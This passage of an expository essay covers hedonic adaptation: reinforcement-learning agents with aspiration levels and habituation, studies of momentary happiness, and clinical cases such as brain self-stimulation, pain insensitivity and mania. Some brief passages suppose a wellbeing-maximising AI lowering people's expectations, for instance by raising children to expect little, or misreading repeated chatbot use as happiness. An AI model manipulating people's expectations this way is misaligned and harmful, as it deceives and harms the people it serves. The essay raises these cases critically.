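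Habituation was more useful in the larger grid, where it corrected a problem caused by comparison. In a version of that grid where each meal sent the agent back to the start, the comparing agent came to rate the starting square so low that it began to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, it took three steps instead of one. Habituation prevented this by making a bad square seem less bad once the agent expected little of it. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life worked equally well.

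It matters a great deal which component helped, because removing hedonic adaptation would leave a fixed aspiration level in place. An agent that compares every meal with 0.9 gets the same 0.1 from the thousandth meal as from the first, so a fixed aspiration level isn't adaptation.

The experiments also showed that agents can do badly when their aspirations are too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 receives +0.1 on every empty square, so Dubey and colleagues expect it would most likely never find the food. Agents with very high aspirations also did badly, and the most successful agents were usually somewhat dissatisfied by this measure.

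### The same behavior with higher rewards

The comparing agent's success seems to suggest that learning well requires low rewards, but an optimistic agent can do the same thing without them. Take two agents that follow the standard learning rule, in which an agent adjusts its estimate Q by a fraction of the prediction error. Agent A receives *r* − ρ and starts with all its estimates at 0. Agent B receives the full *r* and starts with all its estimates at K = ρ / (1 − γ). As long as B's estimates are all higher than A's by K, B's prediction error is

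r + γ(Q_next + K) − (Q_now + K)
= r − (1 − γ)K + γ·Q_next − Q_now
= (r − ρ) + γ·Q_next − Q_now

and the last line is A's prediction error. The two agents therefore adjust their estimates by the same amount, the difference between them stays at K, and they rank every action in the same order. Given the same random moves, they take the same path for as long as the task lasts.

Dubey and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so an aspiration level of 0.9 is equivalent to starting with estimates of 90, while staying on the food forever is worth 100. B's initial estimates therefore rate every square nearly as high as permanent food, and B keeps exploring because each square it tries turns out to be worth less than its estimate.

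Over 2,500 steps, the comparing agent collected 2,097 units of food but lost 0.9 in reward at every step, so its total reward before weighting was −153. Its optimistic twin would take the same steps and receive +2,097.

Dubey and colleagues report from supplementary tests that comparison could not be reduced to an optimistic start. The two are algebraically equivalent when the aspiration level is fixed, the starting estimate is exactly ρ / (1 − γ) and the task never ends, so presumably one of these conditions did not hold in their tests.

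Habituation can be rewritten in a similar way. For an agent that learns only from Expect, the prediction error is

w₂(r − Q_now) + γ·Q_next − Q_now
= (1 + w₂) × [ w₂/(1 + w₂) · r + γ/(1 + w₂) · Q_next − Q_now ]

The bracket is the error of an ordinary agent with a smaller discount factor, and the factor in front makes it learn faster. In the world with moving food, the best habituating agent had a weight of 0.9, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.52 and makes each adjustment 1.9 times as large. Such an agent never rates the food much above the value of a single meal, so it gives up an empty site quickly. An agent that enjoyed every meal in full would make the same choices if it were as short-sighted and revised its estimates as quickly. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99 for all their agents and acknowledge that they did not study in detail how discounting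 interacts with expectations. Their results therefore show that agents benefit from some way to abandon what used to work, but not that past successes must stop feeling good.

But no single starting estimate can imitate an aspiration level that keeps moving. In a simpler set of experiments, agents chose repeatedly among ten slot machines. When the machines' average payouts kept drifting, agents with a steadily rising aspiration level earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for agents that learned from plain payouts and 30,880 for those with a fixed aspiration level. A rising aspiration level lowers the agent's estimate of the machine it just used but not its estimates of the others, so the agent keeps going back to try them. The reward the agent learned from fell steadily even as its earnings grew.

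Even this kind of exploration may not require dissatisfaction. When the payouts stayed the same, the best agent added a bonus to its estimate for any machine it had rarely tried. It earned 4,876, while the best agent with a moving aspiration level earned 4,796. The bonus affects which machine the agent chooses without subtracting anything from the payout. This standard version of the bonus did worse than comparison after the payouts suddenly changed, because it was not designed for changing payouts. When all ten machines were nearly equally good, comparison only lowered rewards.

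### Happiness as prediction error

The optimistic twin is better off only if happiness corresponds to reward. Daswani and Leike (2015) argue in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that it does not. They identify reward with pleasure and define an agent's happiness as its prediction error. One of their reasons is the constant-shift result. Adding 5 to every reward makes no essential difference to the agent's problem, so they think it should not make the agent happier.

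Their definition has two parts, the payout and the good news. In their example, a flight attendant gives Mary a free drink on a plane, a better payout than she expected. Then the intercom announces that the engines have failed. She still has the drink, but her prospects are now much worse, so she is unhappy. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed little and she could have enjoyed the drink.

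Under this definition, the comparing agent and its optimistic twin are equally unhappy. The comparing agent gets a reward of −0.9 from its first empty square. The twin avoids this low reward and gets 0, but it had expected 90, so its prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 90 − 90, which is also −0.9.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. It can still be lucky or unlucky, but luck averages out. They take this to be the hedonic treadmill, because people learn to predict correctly again after a lasting change. The theorem implies that no lasting circumstance can make a well-informed person happier or unhappier on average. That is hard to reconcile with the German men who were still dissatisfied after years of unemployment, unless each month without work disappointed them again. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that their definition of happiness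 doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others, and suggest that biological differences, such as hormone levels, may move a person's baseline.

If happiness is prediction error, a wellbeing maximizer has a reason to keep people's expectations low. Suppose a man's rewards never fall below 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and his estimate of his prospects is stuck at −10. Even a day with no reward then produces a prediction error of 0 + 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1, so he is pleasantly surprised every day. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent whose estimates were all fixed this low would not take any sensible actions, because it could not tell good prospects from bad ones.

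Frightening people and then relieving them would be a poor way to exploit this. Lowering the man's expectations from 0 to −10 is itself bad news, producing an error of −9.9 that takes 99 days to offset at +0.1 a day. A maximizer would do better to choose people who had never expected much, or to lower expectations so gradually that nobody noticed. For example, it might bring up children to expect little from school, work and friends.

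Low expectations can also keep an agent from reaching something better. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is and receive 0 forever, or accept a reward of −1 once to reach a place that gives it 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at 0. A slightly optimistic agent moves and has one bad step, followed by a long run of pleasant surprises that shrink as it learns. Similarly, someone convinced that evening classes are useless won't take them, and so avoids the disappointment of a failed exam but misses the chance of a better job.

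### Goals that lose their pull

An agent built by Daswani and Leike's definition feels surprises, but still acts to collect rewards. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that prediction errors also determine which goals an agent takes up. The question is how an agent could choose its own goals, as people do when they decide to learn the violin. An agent that gave itself a reward for reaching a goal and then simply maximized reward would pick the nearest easy goal and stay there. Gershman's alternative is to choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of all the prediction errors that the agent can expect on the way. Most of the terms in this sum cancel, leaving

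expected prediction error = value − estimated value

The estimate stays fixed while the agent works toward the goal, so subtracting it is another constant shift, and the agent still takes the best route. But the subtraction does affect which goal the agent chooses. Before the agent knows how to get through a maze, its estimate is far below what it could achieve, so the maze attracts it. Once it has learned the way, the difference between value and estimate is zero, and it moves on to something else. Goals that are far too hard don't attract it either, because it couldn't make progress on them.

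Gershman also considers an agent that cheats by counting every situation as rewarding. If each step brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, every situation has a value of 100. But the agent soon learns to expect 100, and the difference between what it gets and what it expects returns to zero. On this account, someone who decided to count every day as a triumph would soon lose interest in triumphs.

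The protection is incomplete. An agent that declared everything rewarding would still get a burst of positive errors before its estimates caught up. Gershman also allows for a mixed agent that gives some weight to value itself, since people return to restaurants they already know are good. If that weight were 0.2, the agent that declared everything rewarding would permanently score 0.2 × 100 = 20. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in this weight, and that it may determine how prone they are to fooling themselves.

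*Subjective functions* contains no simulations, and Gershman writes that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The supporting evidence comes from experiments by others. For example, people often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays less in total. But people who simply disliked pay cuts would have much the same preference.

If the proposal is right, goals must stop motivating people who have reached them, or nobody would take up new ones. This has more to do with wanting than with liking. A violinist could stop practicing a piece she had mastered and still love playing it at parties.

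### Why a reward number is not a feeling

None of these agents reported how it felt. Dubey and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward *f* is an agent's happiness to see what follows, and they acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between liking and wanting. Daswani and Leike set aside the question of whether their agents experience anything.

The constant-shift result is a good reason not to infer an agent's feelings from its total reward. The comparing agent ends with a total of −153 and its optimistic twin with +2,097, although they visit the same squares in the same order. If reward were feeling, one would have had a bad life and the other a wonderful one, and no test of their behavior could reveal which was which. Zero is an arbitrary point on this scale, as it is on the Celsius scale. Prediction errors don't have this problem, because a constant drops out of them once the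 agent has learned to expect it. But a weather service that compares each day's temperature with its forecast also computes prediction errors, and it presumably feels nothing.

The simulations can show that a certain signal helps an agent find food, but testing whether people's feelings behave like that signal requires experiments on people.

### Small gambles and momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while they made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble, with prizes of up to £3. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. They began with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that could easily be chance.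 This equation described the ratings best:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁·Σφ^(t−j)·CR(j) + w₂·Σφ^(t−j)·EV(j) + w₃·Σφ^(t−j)·RPE(j)

CR is the guaranteed amount the person chose, EV is the average payout of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error, the difference between the gamble's actual payout and that average. The sums run over all the choices so far. The forgetting factor φ gives older choices less weight. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had 8 percent of the effect of £1 won just now. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline mood.

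Daswani and Leike quote typical weights of 0.52 for certain sums, 0.35 for expectations and 0.80 for prediction errors. A coin toss for £2 or nothing has an average payout of £1. Winning it adds 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15 to happiness, slightly more than the 1.04 from being given £2 for certain. Losing adds 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, although the person is no poorer. Someone who wrongly expected only 50p from the toss would be happier by 0.225 after either result, but would have enjoyed the wait less, because looking forward to a good gamble is pleasant. Low expectations therefore raise happiness less in this equation than in Daswani and Leike's definition.

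Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 people who could always see their total winnings, and with 21 who learned the results of only some gambles. They then ran a shorter version on smartphones with 18,420 people. Each time, all three terms had positive weights, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expectations. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one preregistered repeat of the study, by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021, as successful. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants were less happy on average when a partner received either more or less than they did.

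This equation mostly describes how the effect of a single event fades, such as a win that stops mattering after ten more choices. People often cite it as evidence for the hedonic treadmill, but that would require adaptation to a lasting change. Under the equation, a person who received a guaranteed £1 at every step would stay happier by 0.52 / (1 − 0.61), or about 1.3, for as long as the payments continued. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that in a changing world people would update their expectations and so adapt to a lasting improvement. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because the payouts did not change in this way. They also found that happiness did not increase as winnings accumulated, which is closer to real adaptation, though £8.51 hardly changes anyone's circumstances.

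The largest recent study supports the idea that baseline and reactivity can vary separately in people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, studied 2,043 people in five experiments, four of which used the gambling task. Prediction errors again mattered more than expectations. People with traits specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors, those with traits specific to anxiety reacted somewhat more, and the distress common to both conditions went with a lower baseline. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* likewise treats the equation's constant as a person's set point. These are differences between people, and neither study tried to change anyone's baseline, so an engineer still wouldn't know whether raising one person's baseline would leave their reactions intact.

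### Learning without a bigger prize

Reward and learning usually go together, because a surprising win is also informative. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated them in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, but these amounts were random and didn't help predict the next race. The players had to learn which car won more often. In one version the better car won 80 percent of the time throughout, and in the other the cars swapped roles every 20 races.

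The players took the size of the prize into account when they bet, but it had little effect on their happiness afterward, which depended on how surprising the win or loss was. If a car won when they thought it had a 20 percent chance, the prediction error was 0.8, whether the prize was 5 points or 50. In the stable version, these errors explained 50 percent of the variation in happiness, while errors that included the size of the prize explained 38 percent.

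This fits the idea that feelings help people learn, but a simpler explanation may be that people just like winning. An equation that counted only recent wins and losses, not expectations, did almost as well in the stable version and slightly better in the changing one. Players also revised their opinions of the cars about three times as fast when the odds kept changing, but the number of past races that affected their happiness stayed about the same. If happiness were the signal that people learn from, that number should probably have changed too.

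The experiment shows that feelings follow information that is useful for learning, but not that people need those feelings to learn. To test whether they do, researchers would have to change how a win feels without changing what the player knows about it.

### Mood as a sign of momentum

Eran Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, and so indicates over a longer timescale whether things are getting better or worse. Suppose that a forager picks 10, 12, 14 and 16 pieces of fruit on successive days, and then 16 every day after that. If he expects each day to match the one before, his errors are 2, 2, 2, and then 0. If his mood starts at 0 and moves halfway toward the latest error each day, it rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 while the harvest is improving, then falls to 0.9 and 0.4 when the harvest stays at its highest level.

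Such a mood would be useful because good fortune tends to come in runs. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of early spring, when fruit on one tree means that other trees will soon have fruit too. A forager in a good mood slightly overrates what he finds, so his expectations catch up with the season sooner. If his mood never faded, he would go on expecting improvement after the season had peaked, and would keep walking to trees that were no better than the last. This is the most specific harm to learning that anyone has proposed would come from removing adaptation. Raising his baseline mood might avoid it, if he judged the season by how his mood differed from its usual level.

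The evidence for this account is mixed. Carrillo and colleagues had 163 volunteers do up to three kinds of task (gambles, a quiz and a series of puzzles) and compared six equations for their mood. The best equation added up recent successes and failures without subtracting expectations. It included an effect of mood on how people perceived their results, as Eldar's account requires, but this effect was positive for some people and negative for others, and averaged about zero. The researchers also showed with simulated data that the effect is hard to measure, so they could have missed a real one. In 30 to 46 percent of participants, depending on the task, the best equation did no better than a straight line.

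Leaving out expectations matters less than it seems, because the tasks did not get steadily easier or harder. If a person expects roughly the same result every time, subtracting that expectation only changes the constant. To tell the two kinds of equation apart, researchers would need a task in which conditions improved and then stayed good. If mood indicates momentum, it should rise and then return to normal. In an earlier paper, several of the same researchers proposed instead that mood reflects how much reward the world generally offers, minus the effort of getting it. On that view, mood should stay high for as long as conditions stay good, and the fading in the surveys and cash trials would need another explanation.

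## Clinical cases of altered pleasure, mood and pain

Doctors have sometimes changed how patients feel without changing their circumstances, usually while treating something else. Stimulating the brain with electrodes can be rewarding even when nothing good has happened, and a few rare mutations leave people without pain from birth. These cases come closest to an experiment in which a feeling changes while the facts stay the same, which the betting games could not provide. However, there are few such cases, and nearly all changed several things at once.

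### Pressing a lever for current

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into parts of their own brains. Olds later wrote that hungry rats often ignored food to keep pressing. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that run uphill over hurdles or endure foot shocks to reach such a lever, and that may press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion. It also includes an unpublished story about macaques at an air-force base that refused to let go of the device until a mechanic pulled it away with a motor built to retract aircraft landing gear.

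A rat that has eaten enough stops eating, but current from an electrode apparently stays rewarding. In 2004, A. David Redish proposed an explanation for addictive drugs that might also fit electrodes. He suggested that a drug adds a fixed amount to the prediction error, so the error persists even when the rat expects the drug. Suppose this amount is 1 and the rat adjusts its estimates by a tenth of each error. Its estimate of a food pellet settles at the pellet's value, but its estimate of the drug rises by at least 10 points over a hundred doses and 100 points over a thousand, until the rat prefers the drug to everything else.

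Such a rat could not adapt to the reward, and the result would be disastrous. But Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested the idea with cocaine and found evidence against it. Once rats had learned that one signal predicted the drug, they learned little about a second signal added later, just as they do with food. If cocaine had stayed surprising, they should have learned about the second signal too. Electric current may still work as Redish supposed, but the rats' persistence alone doesn't prove it.

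The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients buttons that sent current through electrodes in their brains. One patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was trying to rid of depression and homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

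B-19 had the button for only a few hours at a time, but a 48-year-old woman described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) could stimulate herself at home. Doctors had put an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged to have her access limited, but each time she soon demanded the device back. Over the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

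Nothing that happened in her family or to her finger made the current less rewarding, so little drew her away from the dial. Her case is the clearest human example of a reward that does not depend on events, but it is only one case, in a woman who already had chronic pain. Portenoy and colleagues found that the current raised glucose use across both halves of her brain, so it did much more than produce a single feeling.

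### Wanting without liking

When doctors observed the woman during stimulation, she said the erotic sensations were often mixed with anxiety. She was also extremely thirsty, felt hot and cold by turns, and never reached orgasm. It is therefore unclear whether the stimulation raised her experienced wellbeing while her life fell apart.

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, thinks that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced little pleasure. He distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the drive to get it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts how this distinction emerged from experiments on taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Most neuroscientists at the time believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure,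 so rats without it should have stopped licking their lips. Berridge and his coworkers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or sought any other reward, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths.

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also produced the opposite effect. When they stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region where rats will work hard to receive electrical current, the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. But the rats did not lick their lips more at sugar, and if anything they gaped at it as though it tasted bitter.

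Wanting and liking can also occur separately in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, can be apathetic about getting a chocolate milkshake but rate its taste as highly as other people do. In one experiment Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

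Wanting without liking would explain much about Heath's patient. He was never quoted as saying the current felt good, and it made him want more sex instead of satisfying him sexually. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes something similar in two patients, who stimulated some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. One of them most often chose a button that irritated him, because it made him feel he was about to recall a memory he could never quite reach.

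More recent patients reacted less dramatically. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in people with severe depression. One man noticed no change in himself but said he had never seen Cologne Cathedral, and he visited it the day after the operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. Neither reported any pleasure from the current, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether it was on.

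Berridge's reinterpretation of the old cases has weaknesses. It relies partly on what is missing from Heath's records, and Heath did write that B-19 felt pleasure. Lip-licking measures only the enjoyment of tastes. But even if some of the stimulation did feel good, we can't tell how good from the number of presses. This matters for a wellbeing maximizer because behavior seemed to be one of the better checks on happiness scores. A system that judged happiness by how often people repeated an activity would have rated Portenoy's patient as extremely happy, and it could make the same mistake about people who keep returning to a chatbot.

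It would also be easy to intensify wanting by accident. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain circuits for liking as small and fragile, and those for wanting as large and robust. The spots where a drug can increase a rat's enjoyment of sugar are each about a cubic millimeter, and applying the same drug a little further back in the nucleus accumbens can make the rat enjoy sugar less while still making it eat more. An engineer who tried to stop pleasures from fading but missed the right spot could leave people wanting things they no longer enjoyed.

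### A patient who asked to be happier

Some brain electrodes do seem to make people happy. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* describes a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose symptoms had already responded rather well to electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new stimulator battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried a series of voltages with him to find the best setting. The man became happier as the voltage rose, but at the top of the range the feeling was so overwhelming that his anxiety increased again. They agreed on a setting in the middle.

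The next day the man said that he felt fine, but asked Synofzik to make him a little happier before he went home. Synofzik refused, partly because moods need room to rise and fall so that good events can still feel good. The forager who feels a 10 at every tree has the same problem, because their mood has no room to rise.

Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in 2012. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, but opposed it for the time being because nobody knew whether it would benefit people, it could do severe harm, and it was expensive. Unlike Portenoy's patient, who could not stop adjusting the dial, this man accepted the refusal, so stimulation doesn't always lead to compulsion. We don't know whether he could have lived well at the higher setting. To find out, someone would have had to leave it there for months and check whether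 bad news still made him sad and good news still pleased him.

Schermer, in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who felt very happy with the stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. Schermer argues that making people feel good is not the same as improving their wellbeing, and that a patient's request to continue may itself be an effect of the stimulation. If this patient's reports were accurate, her experienced wellbeing had still risen. The danger is that feeling happy gave her less reason to look for a treatment that would reduce her symptoms.

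### How the body resists a lasting high

Drugs usually give less pleasure with repeated use, an effect called tolerance. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed an explanation in the 1970s that they called opponent-process theory. A drug first produces a pleasant response, the a-process. The body then counters it with an unpleasant one, the b-process, which starts more slowly and outlasts the drug. What the person feels is the difference between them:

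feeling = a − b

With repeated use, the a-process stays the same while the b-process grows stronger and lasts longer. Suppose the a-process is always worth 10 points and the b-process grows from 2 points to 9.

| | While the drug acts | After it wears off |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | 10 − 2 = +8 | −2 |
| After months of use | 10 − 9 = +1 | −9 |

If the letdown lasts as long as the high, the user gains 6 points overall from the first dose and loses 8 from a later one. The drug user's letdown resembles the encyclopedia salesman's after his unusually good Wednesday, but it deepens with each dose. A larger dose restores the high for a while, then strengthens the opposing reaction.

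The theory also applies to unpleasant experiences. Solomon gave the example of parachutists, who are terrified during their first jumps and dazed afterward. After many jumps, they are only tense beforehand and feel elated for hours after landing. If the theory is right, the mechanism that makes a drug less pleasurable with repeated use also reduces fear, and an AI that blocked it completely would leave an experienced parachutist as frightened as a beginner.

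George Koob and others have since looked for the b-process in the brain and argued that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the distress it causes. Robinson and Berridge disagree. Cocaine is highly addictive, but its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild, and people often relapse months after any withdrawal has ended. The stress chemical that Koob blames for the distress is also released during pleasant meals, and rats sometimes seek out stimulation that releases it.

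In Robinson and Berridge's own theory, repeated drug use sensitizes the dopamine system of vulnerable people, so that reminders of the drug trigger stronger wanting. This effect can last for years, even if the pleasure fades. A person may therefore adapt to the pleasure of a drug and like it less, yet want it more. Robinson and Berridge criticize the opponent-process account of addiction, but they don't deny that tolerance and withdrawal occur. Not everyone who tries a drug becomes addicted. For heroin, between 25 and 40 percent do.

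Tolerance is a serious obstacle to keeping people happy by constantly stimulating the same brain system. But tolerance to drugs doesn't show that the body resists every rise in mood, because drugs deliver sudden surges of chemicals that the brain never otherwise receives. Portenoy's patient kept trying to turn up her stimulation current. She may have developed tolerance, or she may only have wanted more.

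### Children who feel no pain

Unlike most of the feelings in the surveys, pain often doesn't fade until the damage heals. A broken leg hurts again each time a person stands on it, and hurts more when they put more weight on it. People born unable to feel pain don't feel these changes when they put weight on an injury.

Yu, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment*, followed a boy who came to the clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* describes a nine-year-old girl whose right elbow had been deformed for five years without hurting. When her parents brought her in with a limp, her ankle was also out of place. The report attributes many such children's wounds to curiosity, since a child who feels no pain can bite her tongue or touch a stove to see what happens.

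The best-known form of the condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis, is extremely rare, with fewer than 300 well-documented cases. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that nearly 20 percent of affected children once died before the age of three. Missing pain should not be blamed for all of those deaths, because the children also cannot sweat (anhidrosis) and can die of overheating. *Update Review and Clinical Presentation in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis* (Pérez-López, Cabrera-González and colleagues, 2015) also lists intellectual disability as a defining feature of the syndrome, and a child who has trouble learning rules will have more accidents.

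Two comparisons help isolate the effect of being unable to feel pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Syndrome With Hidrosis in a 17-Year-Old Female* concerns a related condition in which people can still sweat at least partly and generally have normal intelligence. People with this condition still often suffer repeated injuries, fractures and chronic infections. In *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, doctors at two Paris hospitals reviewed ten children with skeletal injuries caused by a loss of sensation. Six had been born unable to feel pain, while the other four had spinal defects or cerebral palsy. In both groups, injuries typically follow minor accidents and go unnoticed. Both groups lack sensation, although the second had probably lost more than pain.

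More children now survive, thanks to earlier diagnosis and close supervision. Parents can inspect a child's feet every evening and keep her out of the sun. Other people can therefore provide some of the protection that pain normally gives, but this takes constant attention.

These children's cases show how dangerous it is when a harmful state feels no worse than a safe one, though they don't show what would happen to adults whose pleasures never faded. Someone whose mood stayed at its upper limit would have a milder version of the same problem in every area of life.

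### An alarm that did not hurt

Perhaps such a person could rely on information instead. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to provide it to people with leprosy, first in India and later in Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves, and Brand had concluded that his patients lost fingers and toes mainly because they injured them without noticing. In his memoir *The Gift of Pain*, written with Philip Yancey, he describes trying to build an artificial substitute for pain.

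Brand's team put pressure sensors into gloves and footwear, and a warning sounded when the pressure became dangerous. Patients heard it but often carried on. Flashing lights worked no better. The patients understood the signals, but someone trying to loosen a stuck screw already has a reason to continue, and a light only gives him a competing reason to stop.

Brand then had the sensors trigger an electric shock in a part of the body that could still feel, such as the armpit. This got the patients' attention, but when they wanted to do something that would set off the shock, they switched the system off, did it, and switched it on again. They were trying to avoid the shock rather than the damage. Brand eventually gave up, having concluded that a warning must be both unpleasant and out of the patient's control.

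Brand's experience supports the worry that people can know which option is better without being moved to choose it. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sensors were expensive and wore out quickly, and he was recalling a failed engineering project from memory rather than reporting a controlled trial.

A later British trial had better results with an alarm that didn't hurt. Caroline Abbott and colleagues (2019) studied people with diabetes who had lost feeling in their feet and had already had foot ulcers. Everyone wore insoles with pressure sensors, but only one group got smartwatch alerts to relieve the pressure. The 32 people who got alerts developed four ulcers, and the 26 who did not developed ten, although the second group was followed for less time. After adjustment for follow-up time, the alerts reduced the rate of ulcers by 71 percent. Four people in the alert group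 and six in the other group had at least one ulcer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Brand was therefore probably wrong that a warning has to hurt. The diabetic patients only had to shift their weight for a moment, and they knew what an ulcer was like. A gentle reminder may be enough then. It is less likely to work when someone has to give up something they want, such as a profitable job that is ruining their health. An AI could nag people far more skillfully than a flashing light, but they could still turn off its reminders, as Brand's patients turned off their warnings.

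### Jo Cameron

The most encouraging case is that of a Scottish woman who had hand surgery in Inverness at 66. Most patients need strong painkillers after this surgery, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her, but she has since spoken publicly as Jo Cameron.

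Her doctors describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, not even in a recent car accident. She had married, raised two children and, according to press reports, worked as a teacher. Nobody had diagnosed anything unusual in more than six decades.

Habib and colleagues found two genetic changes in the woman. One was a common variant that reduces the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a chemical the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other was a small deletion in a neighboring stretch of DNA, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related chemicals. Her son, who inherited only the deletion, was partly insensitive to pain. Her mother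 and daughter had no deletion and felt pain normally.

The deletion has this effect because the missing DNA normally helps keep the FAAH gene switched on. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut the same piece of DNA out of human cells in the laboratory, and the gene's activity fell by about half.

If Cameron's good mood comes from these chemicals, they have apparently kept working for a lifetime, so a raised baseline need not provoke the resistance that drugs do. This may be because her body still makes anandamide when it is needed and only clears it away more slowly. Drug companies have tried to get the same effect by blocking the enzyme in adults, but none of their drugs has come into medical use. One failed to relieve pain in people with arthritic knees, and another killed a volunteer, though apparently through effects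 unrelated to the enzyme. Some projects now aim to copy the mutation itself.

Because of her condition, Cameron has cut and burned herself many times, often noticing a burn only when she smelled it. She felt no pain from a hip so badly worn that surgeons had to replace it. She also reported longstanding memory lapses, such as losing a word in mid-sentence or forgetting where she had put her keys. Many people her age would report the same, but drugs that raise anandamide impair short-term memory in animals, so the mutation could be responsible.

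Her wounds also heal unusually fast, and skin cells from her arm closed a gap in a laboratory dish faster than other people's. Her life might have gone worse if she had the same insensitivity to pain but ordinary skin. Mikaeili and colleagues found 797 genes that were at least twice as active in her skin cells as in those of four other women, and 348 that were at most half as active. Nobody knows which of these changes makes her cheerful, or whether a treatment could make other people as cheerful without also making them prone to burns.

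Her case also doesn't show that a person can have a high baseline and an intact gradient. The two questionnaires measure symptoms, and many people with ordinary moods have none, so a score of zero doesn't mean that she is happier than they are. No one has tracked her mood from day to day to see how far it falls after bad news. Her lack of pain and panic suggests that at least part of the gradient is weaker than usual. Her case does show that someone can feel very little distress and still manage work, marriage and children, at least in a country where traffic laws and free hospitals offer some protection.

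### When a high mood takes over

Mania, the elevated phase of bipolar disorder, has much worse effects. People in a manic episode are typically euphoric or irritable for a week or more. They need little sleep, think and talk fast, and overestimate what they can do. Some spend their savings or take sexual risks they later regret, and many end up in the hospital.

One feature of mania resembles a lack of hedonic adaptation. June Gruber and colleagues showed short films to students, some of whom had traits that put them at risk of mania. The at-risk students reported more positive emotion than the others during happy, sad and neutral films, so their good mood responded too little to what they were watching. None of the students were ill, so the result concerns a tendency and not mania itself.

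Brain electrodes can have a similar effect. One woman with a stimulator in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, said she was in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She then bought clothes without restraint. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and began to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money.

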